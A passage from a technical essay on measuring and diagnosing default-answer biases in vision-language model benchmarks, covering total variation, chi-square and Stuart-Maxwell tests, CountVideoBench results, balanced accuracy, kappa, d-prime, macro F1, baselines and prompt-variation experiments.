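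The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it holds exactly for the items tested, however few they are. Reported accuracy also limits TV. If a paper reports 90% accuracy, TV is at most 0.10, and no answer's share of the predictions can exceed its true share by more than ten percentage points. Low accuracy puts almost no limit on the size of a default.

The model in the example had an accuracy of 34.2%, so it was wrong on 65.8% of the pairs. Its prediction distribution made errors on 39% of the pairs unavoidable. It could have avoided the other 26.8% by giving the same answers to different pairs. Geographers divide errors the same way when they check a computer-made map against the ground. In *Death to Kappa*, Pontius and Millones (2011) call the two parts *quantity disagreement* and *allocation disagreement*, and recommend them in place of kappa, a score that corrects accuracy for chance. The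 R documentation for *diffMetrics* defines allocation disagreement as the shortfall from the best match possible given the proportions of the categories, which is the gap between accuracy and the ceiling.

Removing the default would not necessarily gain this model 39 points, because the model might replace "light position" with other wrong answers. A model can also match the truth distribution, as Model B nearly did in the desk test, and still be wrong every time. Suppose a model always answered with the variable that follows the correct one on the list, returning to the top after the last. It would give each answer 250 times, for a TV of zero, and all of its error would be allocation disagreement. TV is therefore best reported with the accuracy and the full table. *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment* (Pontius, Francis and Millones, 2025) reviewed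 200 articles that cited the 2011 paper and found that only a quarter had both dropped kappa and reported the components.

### Chance and sample size

Even a model with no default answer will rarely match the truth distribution exactly. The right test for whether the mismatch is due to chance depends on where the truth distribution came from.

If the designer fixed the number of pairs per target, for instance at 250, only the model's counts can vary by chance, and a chi-square goodness-of-fit test is suitable. The test statistic is the sum, over all answers, of the squared difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the expected count. In the pendulum example it is (390² + 70² + 140² + 180²)/250 = 836. With four answers there are three degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time.

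The earlier twenty-item desk test gives a statistic of 13.4 for Model A, which named the lamp 16 times, and 0.5 for Model B. The first value is significant even with so few items. But two of the expected counts are below five, where the chi-square approximation becomes unreliable, so a simulated or exact p-value would be safer.

A different test is necessary when both sets of counts come from the same items and both are subject to chance. This happens when the items are a random sample of photographs not balanced by correct answer, or when an experimenter compares the answers of two models, or of one model under two prompts. The ordinary chi-square test for comparing two groups assumes that the two sets are independent. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago give the example of 541 customers who each bought coffee twice. The ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is little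 evidence that their choices changed, but the test does not apply because every customer appears in both groups.

The Stuart-Maxwell test handles such pairs. It compares the table's row totals with its column totals, and uses the items on which the two members of a pair disagree to estimate how much the totals could differ by chance. DescTools' *Stuart-Maxwell Marginal Homogeneity Test*, the manual page for one implementation, describes it as an extension of McNemar's test, which covers the case of two answers. If a model wrongly answers "yes" on 40 items and wrongly answers "no" on 15, McNemar's statistic is (40 − 15)²/(40 + 15) = 11.4, and chance would produce a value that large less than once in a thousand tests. The number of correct responses doesn't affect the statistic, so in a table of answers against truths, the test checks whether the errors lean towards particular answers.

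With more answers, the calculation needs a computer. An example in the manual for Stata, a statistics program, compares the opinions of 344 people on two occasions. The number who agreed fell from 141 to 101 and the number who disagreed rose from 120 to 164, which gives a test statistic of 14.78 and a p-value of 0.0006. For the pendulum table, the statistic is 335 with three degrees of freedom. The rows and columns must have the same categories, according to the documentation for statsmodels, a Python library. Refusals can therefore be included when comparing two prompts, since a model can refuse under either. They fit badly into a comparison with the truth because no item has "refusal" as its correct answer, so their share should be reported separately in that case.

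All these tests assume independent items. Questions about the same picture are not independent, so an experimenter with several questions per picture should resample whole pictures to estimate how much the counts vary by chance.

The number of items affects the measures as well as the tests. Suppose a model has no lean and four answers are each correct for a quarter of the items. Chance alone would then produce an average TV of about 0.02 on 1,000 items, 0.07 on 100 and 0.15 on 20. A TV of 0.15 is therefore unremarkable on a test of 20 items but strong evidence of a mismatch on a test of 1,000. On very large tests, a real lean can be highly significant but too small to call a default answer. If a model gave one answer to 26% of 100,000 items instead of 25%, and split the rest equally among the other three, the chi-square statistic would be 53, which is highly significant, but TV would be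 only 0.01 and the ceiling 99%.

### Favoured numbers in CountVideoBench

CountVideoBench is the fullest example of such a count for recent models. Chapus and colleagues generated 2,600 five-second videos in which cubes or spheres of a single colour lie still while the camera turns. The correct count takes 26 values between 5 and 50, clustered around 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, with 100 videos for each value. In nine earlier video benchmarks, by contrast, a few small numbers make up much of the distribution of correct answers. Sixteen models received ten frames from each video and a question such as "How many red cubes are in this video?" In the table, a perfect model's perplexity is 26 because every count is equally common.

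| Model | Exactly right (%) | Within 10% (%) | Gave a number (%) | Distinct numbers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 27.6 | 55.3 | 97.7 | 55 | 38.9 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 26.8 | 56.3 | 98.9 | 16 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 100.0 | 48 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 22.1 | 39.4 | 75.1 | 83 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.7 | 47.7 | 100.0 | 31 | 17.7 |
| AdaReTaKe-72B | 16.7 | 39.1 | 97.5 | 27 | 12.3 |
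| InternVL2.5-78B | 15.8 | 23.4 | 49.7 | 17 | 5.9 |
| AdaReTaKe-7B | 15.1 | 34.4 | 91.1 | 28 | 11.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 14.1 | 27.8 | 69.1 | 21 | 10.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.0 | 38.2 | 97.9 | 16 | 9.4 |
| NVILA-15B | 12.5 | 45.4 | 100.0 | 27 | 14.3 |
| NVILA-8B | 6.6 | 24.5 | 100.0 | 26 | 12.8 |
| VideoLLaMA2-72B | 5.0 | 7.6 | 71.1 | 25 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.9 | 8.9 | 82.2 | 31 | 17.6 |
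| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.9 | 6.1 | 73.7 | 32 | 10.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 5 | 1.1 |
| *Perfect model* | *100* | *100* | *100* | *26* | *26* |

Chapus and colleagues count all non-responses as one extra answer when they calculate perplexity. This explains VideoLLaMA2-7B's perplexity of 1.1, and it lowers the perplexity of InternVL2.5-78B, which gave no number for half the videos. Without non-responses, InternVL2.5-78B's perplexity is about 9 and LLaVA-Video-7B's is just under 8, so LLaVA-Video-7B's numerical answers are more concentrated.

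LLaVA-Video-7B has the second-highest accuracy and the clearest set of default answers. It answered 20 for 716 videos, 30 for 628, 50 for 373, 12 for 224 and 10 for 124. These five numbers make up about 80% of its responses, although each is correct for only 100 videos. The model was wrong on 621 of the 716 videos for which it answered 20, so its 95% accuracy on videos with 20 objects isn't good evidence that it can count to 20. It never answered 40, so it scored zero on the videos with 40 objects.

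Given these counts, the model's accuracy can be at most 39%, because the five favourites can be correct at most 500 times and the model gave other numbers only about 506 times. The totals reported by Chapus and colleagues suggest that the model could count correctly for some videos and used round numbers, or 12, for most of the rest. The five favourites were right in 368 of 2,065 cases (18%), whereas the other answers were right in roughly 330 of 506 (about two thirds). This pattern is less extreme than the paper's description, in which the model falls back on the nearest favourite whenever the true count is not itself a favourite.

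The benchmark's choice of counts may have favoured this habit, because multiples of ten are five of its 26 values (19%) but only five of the 46 whole numbers from 5 to 50 (11%). The average size of a model's errors does not reveal the habit. NVILA-15B and LLaVA-Video-7B had the same root-mean-square error, 6.1 objects, but NVILA-15B was less than half as accurate and gave far more varied answers.

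InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy also rises and falls sharply from one count to the next. It scored between 84% and 91% on videos with 10, 20 or 30 objects, and zero at every count in between except 12. If large counts were simply harder, accuracy would decline steadily, as it does for some models, including GPT-5.4, which fell from 95% at 5 objects to 7% at 20.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-pro have perplexities above 26, so their answers are spread more widely than the correct counts. Neither model has a dominant answer, but both favour some numbers and avoid others. To detect this, Chapus and colleagues compare how often a model gives each number with how often it gives the two numbers below and the two above. The *local excess* at a number is its frequency minus the highest of the four neighbouring frequencies. For the *local deficit*, they take the higher frequency on each side and subtract the number's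 own frequency from the lower of these two. For example, if a model gave the numbers from 18 to 22 respectively 40, 60, 190, 70 and 50 times, the local excess at 20 would be 190 − 70 = 120. If it had given 20 only 10 times, the local deficit would be 60 − 10 = 50. For a perfect model, neither measure would be above zero at any number.

GPT-5.4's largest local excess was 126, at 39, and its largest local deficit was 114, at 30. Both 39 and 30 are correct for 100 videos. Gemini-3.1-pro's largest local excess was 53, at 36, and its largest local deficit was 57, at 27, though neither 36 nor 27 is ever correct in the benchmark. Both models' irregularities are much milder than LLaVA-Video-7B's. GPT-5.4 came within 10% of the correct count on 70.5% of the videos, which it could not have done without using the frames.

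People do not show the same pattern. Twenty volunteers counted the objects in 104 of the videos from the same ten frames and were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the best models on those videos. The volunteers had unlimited time, so the comparison shows that the objects can be counted but doesn't control for effort. Their accuracy fell gradually, from about 99% at the smallest counts to 74% at 50, and their average perplexity was 27.3. GPT-5.4's perplexity was 23.6 on these 104 videos, down from 30.6 on the full set, because rare answers have fewer chances to appear in a small sample. Perplexities are comparable only over the same items.

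Chapus and colleagues also tried three wordings of the question on three of the models. The wording changed accuracy considerably, from 26.8% to 18.7% for LLaVA-Video-7B, and in one case raised InternVL2.5-8B's perplexity from 9.4 to 16.0. But the gaps remained. Eight counts, including 21, 29 and 41, stayed at zero for all three models under all three wordings. LLaVA-Video-7B also still scored zero at 40, as it did with either shape and with all five colours.

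### Choosing the right comparison

An even spread of answers is ideal on a balanced test such as CountVideoBench, but not on most tests. Suppose that in the pendulum example the light had been the target in 640 pairs, and the other three variables in 180, 110 and 70. The model's entropy and perplexity would be unchanged, but its TV would be zero and it would have no default answer. A model that named each variable 250 times would look neutral, but its TV would be 0.39 and its accuracy could not exceed 61%.

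Pooling different kinds of question masked the answer patterns in the early VQA data, and it can also hide a model's default completely. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question about whether an object is present and "no" to every question about whether two objects touch. If there are equal numbers of both kinds, and half the correct answers in each are "yes", the pooled predictions are split evenly and TV is zero, but TV within each kind of question is 0.5.

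An early attempt to deal with this was the *distribution score* in *GQA* (2019), a dataset with more than 22 million computer-generated questions about photographs. According to Stanford's page for the benchmark, the score is a chi-square statistic that compares the model's answers with the correct ones within each group of questions, such as all those about the colour of apples, averaged over the groups. Lower scores are better. A baseline that gave the most common answer for each broad type of question, such as colour, scored 130.86. The best model scored 5.34, and one that received the questions without the images scored 17.93.

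The grouping strongly affects the score. A second baseline, which gave the most common answer for each narrow group and so always gave the same colour for apples, scored 21.56. This looks far better than 130.86, although it too used one fixed answer per group. The scoring program probably explains the difference. The copy in *gqa evaluation* (haotian-liu, 2023) compares answers within the broad types, not the narrow groups in Stanford's description. If the published scores used the same grouping, the second baseline's fixed answers for apples, tables and shirts would have combined into a varied distribution of colours. Scoring within the narrow groups would have shown that it gave only one answer in each.

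The program also computes chi-square from raw counts and gives larger groups more weight, so the score grows with the number of questions and can't be compared between datasets of different sizes. Computing total variation distance (TV) within each group would avoid that problem if the groups are large enough for chance to have little effect.

Defaults can also differ between datasets that seem to test the same skill. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues, 2026) asked models including Gemini 3.1 Pro whether people were performing exercises correctly. On two of three datasets, the models judged the exercise correct far more often than it was. The researchers then added guidelines that described either good form or common errors. Describing good form made the models more likely to judge an exercise correct on two datasets and less likely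 on the third, where the task was to list errors. In a single tally over all three datasets, these opposite shifts would partly cancel out.

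## Working out what a default answer does to the score

The distribution of correct answers and the model's *per-answer recall* are enough to calculate how far a default answer raises or lowers a score. The recall for an answer is the share of items with that correct answer that the model gets right.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

If qₖ is again the truth share of answer k, and rₖ is the model's recall for it, then

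accuracy = Σ qₖrₖ.

A model that always gives the same answer has a recall of 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, so its accuracy equals the share of test items for which that answer is correct.

In the invented pendulum test of 1,000 pairs, the model was right on 80% of the pairs in which the light was the target. This figure, its recall, was 28% for the pendulum angle, 16.8% for the shadow's length and 12% for its position. Each variable was the target in a quarter of the pairs, so the accuracy was the average of the four recalls, 34.2%. If the light had been the target in 70% of the pairs and each other variable in 10%, the same recalls would have given an accuracy of 61.7%. With the light at 10% and the others at 30% each, the accuracy would have been 25.0%.

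This calculation assumes that recall stays the same when the mix changes. That is reasonable if the designer adds or removes pairs of each kind at random, but not if the added pairs are easier or harder than the old ones.

### Solving some items and defaulting on the rest

Suppose that a model solves a share s of the items and gives its default on all the others, and that the default is correct on a share t of the test. If the solved items fall evenly over the answers, the default is also correct on a share t of the unsolved items, and

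accuracy = s + (1 − s)t.

The table gives the accuracy of a model that solves 30% of the items on three tests.

| Share of items for which the default is correct | Constant answerer | Model that solves 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 37% |
| 25% | 25% | 47.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |

The same ability therefore produces scores from 37% to 79%. A reader who knows t can recover s as (accuracy − t)/(1 − t).

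In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) report this quantity as "lift", taking t from the best rule that ignores the image. They asked 18 models to classify organisms in photographs. Average accuracy was 72.5% for the phylum, a very broad group, and 54.5% for the narrower class. But half the photographs showed chordates, so always answering "Chordata" would score 50% on the phylum question, and three models did worse than that. The best constant answer for the class would score only 10%. The models' lift was therefore slightly higher for the class (0.49) than for the phylum (0.45), despite the much lower accuracy.

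The formula depends heavily on the solved items being spread evenly over the answers, because solving an item raises the score only if the default would have been wrong on it. With s = 0.3 and t = 0.7, accuracy could range from 70%, if the model solves only items its default would have got right, to 100%, if it solves all the items its default would have got wrong. A model that detects large lamps easily and also defaults to "lamp" would score near the lower end.

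Splitting a classifier into an infallible part and a random part is an old idea. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) describes Türk's Ground Truth Index, which estimates the share of items that the infallible part handles, and warns that the index's independence assumption rarely holds. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how far a default could move a score than for measuring a model's ability.

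### Two models, 670 questions

The same-or-different questions from Wu and Latecki show how much the choice of measure can matter. Of the 670 pairs, 168 matched and 502 differed. The published recalls for Qwen3.5, which tended to answer "different", and InternVL3.5, which tended to answer "same", are enough to recover the counts and calculate the other measures.

| | Qwen3.5 | InternVL3.5 | Always "different" |
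|---|---|---|---|
| Right on same pairs (of 168) | 43 (25.6%) | 128 (76.2%) | 0 |
| Right on different pairs (of 502) | 487 (97.0%) | 260 (51.8%) | 502 (100%) |
| Accuracy | 79.1% | 57.9% | 74.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61.3% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0 |
| d′ (d-prime) | 1.23 | 0.76 | undefined |
| Macro F1 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Qwen3.5 leads by 21 points on accuracy. InternVL3.5 leads on balanced accuracy, which is the unweighted average of the per-class recalls, but Qwen3.5 leads again on kappa and d′.

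Which model has the higher accuracy depends on the share of different pairs in the test. The two models would score the same, by the weighted-average formula, if about 53% of the pairs were different. Qwen3.5 would score higher than InternVL3.5 above that share and lower below it.

Tuning a model for accuracy can strengthen its default. As a reference point, Wu and Latecki fitted thresholds for turning each model's probabilities into answers, using the test's own correct answers. Average accuracy over eight models rose from 72.4% to 83.0% on all 957 questions. On the 670 questions about pairs, recall rose from 72.2% to 97.6% for different pairs but fell from 58.0% to 31.1% for same pairs, and balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 64.3%. The tuned models gained accuracy mainly by answering "different" almost every time.

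### Balanced accuracy: every answer counts equally

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy a model would have if every answer were correct equally often and its recall for each answer stayed the same. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) also describes it as the probability that the model is right on an item drawn by first choosing an answer at random, then choosing a random item for which that answer is correct. With n possible answers, any strategy that ignores the image scores 1/n on average, whether it guesses evenly or always gives the same answer.

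In the earlier desk test, Models A and B had the same accuracy, but Model A had a balanced accuracy of 33% and Model B 43%. Model A's was lower because most of its correct answers were for the most common target.

A model can have a high balanced accuracy even if its recalls differ widely. Opitz re-examined a contest to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, in which the organisers ranked systems by balanced accuracy. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%. The fifth-placed system had more even recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, and the highest accuracy of the leading systems. If evenness matters, the geometric mean of the recalls is more informative, because one low recall lowers it sharply. The geometric mean is 50% for Qwen3.5, 63% for InternVL3.5 and zero for any model that always gives the same answer.

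Balanced accuracy is also less certain than accuracy when some answers are rarely the correct ones. In the Wu and Latecki test, it gives each pair whose correct answer is "same" three times the weight of a pair whose correct answer is "different". InternVL3.5 leads by 2.7 points in balanced accuracy, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points if the two models' errors are unrelated, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

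Different kinds of failure can produce the same low score. On one of the exercise datasets that Monte e Freitas and colleagues used, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 51.7%, barely above the 50% that a model would get by always giving the same answer or by guessing at random. Telling which of the two it resembled requires a count of how often it gave each answer.

The term "balanced accuracy" can also mislead, because its definition varies. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) defines it differently for tests with several answers. For each answer, it averages the recall with the share of other items on which the model correctly avoids that answer. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% under this definition, however many answers there are. A score of 50% on a four-way test could therefore reflect real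 ability under the other definition but none under this one.

### Kappa: agreement beyond the model's own answer frequencies

Cohen's kappa compares a model's accuracy with the accuracy it would get if it gave each answer just as often, but attached the answers to items at random. This chance level is Σ pₖqₖ, where pₖ is the share of the model's responses that give answer k. Then

kappa = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance).

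Qwen3.5 answered "different" 612 times and "same" 58 times, so its chance level is 70.6%. Its accuracy is 8.5 points higher, out of a possible 29.4, which gives a kappa of 0.29. InternVL3.5 answered "different" only 300 times, so its chance level is 47.4%. Its accuracy is 10.5 points higher, out of a possible 52.6, which gives a kappa of 0.20.

InternVL3.5 therefore beats its own chance level by more points than Qwen3.5 beats its own, and balanced accuracy gives the same order. Dividing by the room left above chance reverses that order, because Qwen3.5's answer frequencies are closer to the truth distribution, which raises its chance level and leaves it less room to improve. A model whose default is the most common correct answer can benefit from this division, although a model that always gives the same answer still scores exactly zero.

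Kappa therefore measures agreement on this particular mix of items. Opitz shows that when each answer is correct for the same number of items, kappa equals balanced accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. If the test had equal numbers of same and different pairs and each model's recalls stayed the same, Qwen3.5 would have a kappa of 0.23 and InternVL3.5 0.28, which would reverse their ranking by kappa.

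### d′: telling the cases apart

Researchers use d′ to separate a person's or model's ability to tell two cases apart from its preference for one of the answers. The measure comes from signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models. In this theory, an observer has some amount of evidence on each trial and reports a signal, here a match between the two things, when the evidence exceeds a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average evidence for same pairs and for different pairs, in units of the spread of the evidence. The criterion, c, gives the position of the threshold.

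The calculation needs only the share of same pairs on which the model answers "same", H, and the share of different pairs on which it wrongly does so, F. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, and

d′ = z(H) − z(F), c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

For Qwen3.5, H is 25.6% and F is 3.0%, which correspond to positions of −0.656 and −1.883 and give a d′ of 1.23. For InternVL3.5, H is 76.2% and F is 48.2%, which correspond to positions of 0.712 and −0.045 and give a d′ of 0.76. The criterion is 1.27 for Qwen3.5, which answered "same" only when the evidence was strong, and −0.33 for InternVL3.5, which did so on little evidence.

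If the theory holds, moving each model's threshold to the neutral point would remove its lean and leave d′ unchanged. Qwen3.5 would then be right on about 73% of both kinds of pair and InternVL3.5 on about 65%. Balanced accuracy would rise by 12 points for Qwen3.5 but only one point for InternVL3.5, because Qwen3.5's strong lean was lowering its balanced accuracy more.

The same answers support the opposite ranking if we assume that the model either recognises the correct answer with certainty or has no information and guesses. This is the mixture model, except that the guesses can vary. Memory researchers call it the two-high-threshold model, and *‘Forget me (not)?’*, a study of directed forgetting, uses it to separate recognition from bias. The theory's estimate of the share of solved items is H − F, which for two answers equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. By this estimate, InternVL3.5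 would be solving 28% of the pairs and Qwen3.5 23%. When it had no information, Qwen3.5 would guess "different" about 96% of the time, and InternVL3.5 about 33%.

The conflict between balanced accuracy and d′ therefore depends partly on whether the evidence is graded. VLMs compute graded probabilities, so the all-or-nothing account is hard to take literally. But d′ also assumes that the evidence is normally distributed, with equal spread for same and different pairs. If the spread for same pairs were more than about 1.34 times the spread for different pairs in both models, InternVL3.5 would again rank higher.

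A single pair of rates is not enough to test this assumption. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, use simulations of memory tests to argue that differences in bias can look like differences in ability with both d′ and H − F. They prefer dₐ, a related measure that allows the two spreads to differ. *Represented but misread* (2026) provides some support for using signal detection with language models. Attempts to shift the models' response bias mainly moved the criterion, and sensitivity stayed roughly the same. Those models judged texts, so the result may not apply to images.

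An experimenter who has the answer probabilities can avoid choosing a threshold by computing the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen item with the answer "yes" gets a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen item with the answer "no". Wu and Latecki report 0.75 for their models' direct answers, where chance is 0.5, so the probabilities contained a good deal of information that the final answers lost because of the models' biases towards "yes" or "no".

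A constant answerer's d′ can't be calculated directly, because z is infinite when a rate is 0 or 1. Rayeed and colleagues use the usual correction, which adds half a response to the count behind each rate and one item to each total. In their test of whether two photographs show the same animal, half the pairs matched, so a constant answerer would correctly get a d′ of zero. One model, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, had a d′ of exactly zero and an accuracy of 50.0%. On an unbalanced test, the correction can make a constant answerer appear to have some ability. With 168 same and 502 different pairs, always answering "different" would give a d′ of about 0.34.

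### Macro F1

Many papers report macro F1 when some answers are correct more often than others. The F1 for an answer is twice the number of times the model correctly gives it, divided by the sum of the number of times the model gives it and the number of times it is the right answer. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the answers.

If a constant answerer's answer is correct on a share t of the items, its F1 for that answer is 2t/(1 + t). It is zero for all the others, so with n possible answers

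macro F1 = 2t/[n(1 + t)].

Always answering "different" on the 670 pairs gives a macro F1 of 0.43. On a balanced test, a constant answerer scores 0.33 with two possible answers and 0.10 with four, while guessing uniformly at random scores 0.50 and 0.25. Macro F1 therefore separates a constant answerer from a guesser, unlike balanced accuracy. However, the constant answerer's score changes with the mix of correct answers, so a macro F1 of 0.43 means little to a reader who does not know t.

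Qwen3.5's lead on macro F1 also depends on the mix of same and different pairs. Its F1 is 0.87 for "different" and 0.38 for "same", compared with 0.65 and 0.48 for InternVL3.5. Wrong "same" answers lower InternVL3.5's score especially sharply because there are so many different pairs it can get wrong in this way.

A second formula with the same name averages recall and precision (the share of a model's uses of an answer that are correct) separately over the answers, then combines the two averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) found that the two versions can rank classifiers differently. Here they agree on the order, with the second giving 0.68 for Qwen3.5 and 0.62 for InternVL3.5. They also give a constant answerer the same score, if precision counts as zero for answers it never gives. Papers often don't state which version they used. Opitz looked at 42 papers describing shared classification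 contests and found a formula for the chosen measure in only 23.8%.

### Is chance correction needed when the truth is known?

Cohen designed kappa for two people labelling the same items, neither of whom is known to be right. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that because a benchmark has correct answers, the goal is accuracy rather than consistency between two labellers, so correcting for chance is irrelevant.

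Collot and colleagues were choosing between "judges", programs that grade the output of language models, to compare how often those models misbehave. If a judge flags a share H of the real violations and a share F of the harmless responses, the difference it measures between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by H − F. Balanced accuracy therefore ranks judges correctly for this purpose, while accuracy may not. In one of their examples, only 8.3% of responses were violations. Judge A flagged 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B flagged 57% and passed 92%. Judge B had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but Judge A had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%. The same reasoning applies to a VLM used to estimate how often something occurs in a collection of images.

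Scores are corrected for chance because some correct answers are lucky guesses. *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison* (2011) describes correction as necessary for separating success that would recur on new data from lucky guesses on the test. It also notes that lucky guesses depend on how a classifier works, so an accurate correction would need a separate model of chance for each classifier. A correction that uses only the distribution of true answers, such as the lift, cannot change the ranking by accuracy. Kappa can, because it also uses how often the model gives each answer.

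Critics of kappa disagree about what should replace it. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that on unbalanced data a worse classifier can get a higher kappa. They compare kappa with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the predictions and the truth. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer MCC to balanced accuracy for questions with two answers. MCC's weakness here is that it favours classifiers with uneven answer frequencies, as Opitz notes. It has the same numerator as kappa, accuracy minus chance, but its denominator shrinks as a model's answers become more concentrated. MCC is 0.35 for Qwen3.5 and 0.24 for InternVL3.5, a wider gap than with kappa.

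*Judging the Judges* (2024) objects that kappa's chance term adjusts for differences between two raters' answer frequencies, even though those differences are part of what the researcher wants to measure. It favours Scott's pi, which calculates chance from the average of the two distributions. On the 670 pairs, pi is 0.25 for Qwen3.5 and 0.12 for InternVL3.5. A model that always answered "different" would get a pi of −0.14 but a kappa of zero. Pi is useful for detecting defaults because it penalises a model whose answer frequencies differ from those of the correct answers, but it still depends on the mix of correct answers in the test.

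Balanced accuracy and kappa are closely related. Balanced accuracy also has a fixed chance level, 1/n, for any strategy that ignores the image, and on a balanced test kappa is the same measure on another scale. The two sides still disagree about whether the chance level should depend on the mix of items and on how often the model gives each answer. A benchmark designer can avoid part of this dispute by using the score of the best constant answer, which can be calculated from the list of correct answers without a theory of how a model guesses.

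### What to report beside accuracy

That constant score should appear next to every accuracy figure. Qwen3.5 got only 28 more of the 670 questions right than the constant answerer. InternVL3.5 got 114 fewer right. Its balanced accuracy shows some ability to tell the pairs apart, but the shortfall still matters to anyone who would use it on a similar mix of questions. For questions with two answers, *The Dutch Draw* (2022) constructs a general baseline of this kind for accuracy and other measures.

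If a test has several kinds of question, the baseline should use the best constant answer for each kind. Rayeed and colleagues did this when they asked models to measure beetles from photographs that included a scale bar. Giving the same length and the same width for every beetle would put 41.0% of the measurements within 20% of the true value, and 15 of the 18 models did worse. The researchers caution that a model given only the text of the questions might set a higher baseline than their fixed rules.

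Per-answer recall shows which kinds of items a model got right, and it lets readers estimate accuracy for a different mix of correct answers. If 90% of pairs matched, for example, the published recalls imply that Qwen3.5 would be right about 33% of the time and InternVL3.5 about 74%. Reports should give the number of items behind each recall, because a figure from 168 pairs is much less certain than one from 502. They should also count refusals in that number, because otherwise refusals on hard items could raise a model's recall.

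A reader can work out the full table of predictions against truths from the recalls and the number of items of each kind if there are only two answers and no refusals, but not if there are more answers. For example, if recall for "shadow position" is 12%, the other 88% of responses to those items could be nearly all "light position" or spread over three wrong names. Only the full table shows whether the model has a default or makes scattered errors. A reader can also use it to calculate every measure in this section except AUROC.

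## Testing what drives the default answer

A table comparing a model's answers with the correct ones can show that the model has a default answer, but not why. Komanduri and colleagues suggested that some models favoured "light position" because the light is the most noticeable object in the picture. At least five other explanations would fit the same table. Each explanation implies different results, so an experimenter can tell them apart by changing one feature of the test at a time.

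### Six explanations for "light position"

The prompt's wording could bias a model towards the light, because it names the light first when it describes the scene as "a light source, a pendulum, and the pendulum's shadow". But "light position" comes second in the list of permitted answers, after "pendulum angle", and the causal rule about the light is also second. A model that favours whatever is named first would therefore lean towards the light if the description influenced it most, and towards the pendulum if the list did.

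| Explanation | Change to the test | Result if the explanation is right | What the change leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light stands out | Shrink or dim the light, or start it from a less central place | The model names the light less often | A faint light is also harder to see moving |
| "Light position" is a likelier phrase than the other names | Replace the names with neutral labels, assigned at random for each pair | The model no longer favours the light | The prompt must still explain the labels, and the model may favour one of them |
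| The description names the light first | Name the pendulum or the shadow first | The model favours the variable now named first | The new sentence may also read less naturally |
| The answer's place in the list | Rotate the list so that each name takes each place equally often | The model favours a place, whichever name is in it | Rotation keeps most names next to the same neighbours |
| The model responds to the wording of the question and not its meaning | Ask which variable did *not* change first | The model names the light for both questions | The model may have misread "not" |
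| The model sees the change but decides badly | Ask about each variable in each picture separately, then work out the target from the replies | The replies identify the target even when the direct answer was wrong | Describing one thing is easier than comparing several |

A default answer may have several causes at once, so it is better to test the changes in combination than one at a time. For example, two versions of the description and four rotations of the list make eight prompts for each pair of pictures. Every pair appears with every prompt, so the experimenter can compare a model's answers to the same pictures across prompts, and differences in difficulty between pairs cancel out.

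### How a mild preference becomes a constant answer

Counting answers is a poor way to measure the effect of these changes, because under greedy decoding a small lead produces the same answer as a large one. A model computes a score for each answer, then converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose that, from the text alone, the model gives "light position" a score of 0.5 and each of the other three names a score of 0. The probabilities are then 35.5% for "light position" and 21.5% for each of the others, so greedy decoding picks "light position" every time.

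Now suppose the pictures add 0.3 to the score of the correct answer, whichever it is. When the target is the shadow's length, "light position" has a probability of 33.0%, "shadow length" 27.0% and the other two 20.0% each. The model still names the light for every pair, so it scores 25% on a balanced test, the same as a model that never received the pictures. But its probabilities are still enough to identify every target. For example, "shadow length" has a probability of 27% when it is correct and never more than 20% when it is not.

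Counting answers can make a change to the test look useless or decisive when it is neither. Suppose that reordering the description lowers the light's head start from 0.5 to 0.35, and that renaming the variables would lower it by the same amount. Either change alone leaves the head start above 0.3, so every answer stays the same. Both together reduce it to 0.2, and the model answers every pair correctly. An experimenter who made the changes one after the other and only counted answers would credit the second with the whole improvement.

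Recording the probabilities avoids this mistake. The natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so ln(35.5/21.5) recovers the head start of 0.5, and each change would lower this difference by 0.15. The experimenter needs the probability of each complete name, because "shadow length" and "shadow position" begin with the same word. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of the final word depends heavily on what the model has just written, so sampling several complete responses to each pair is more informative.

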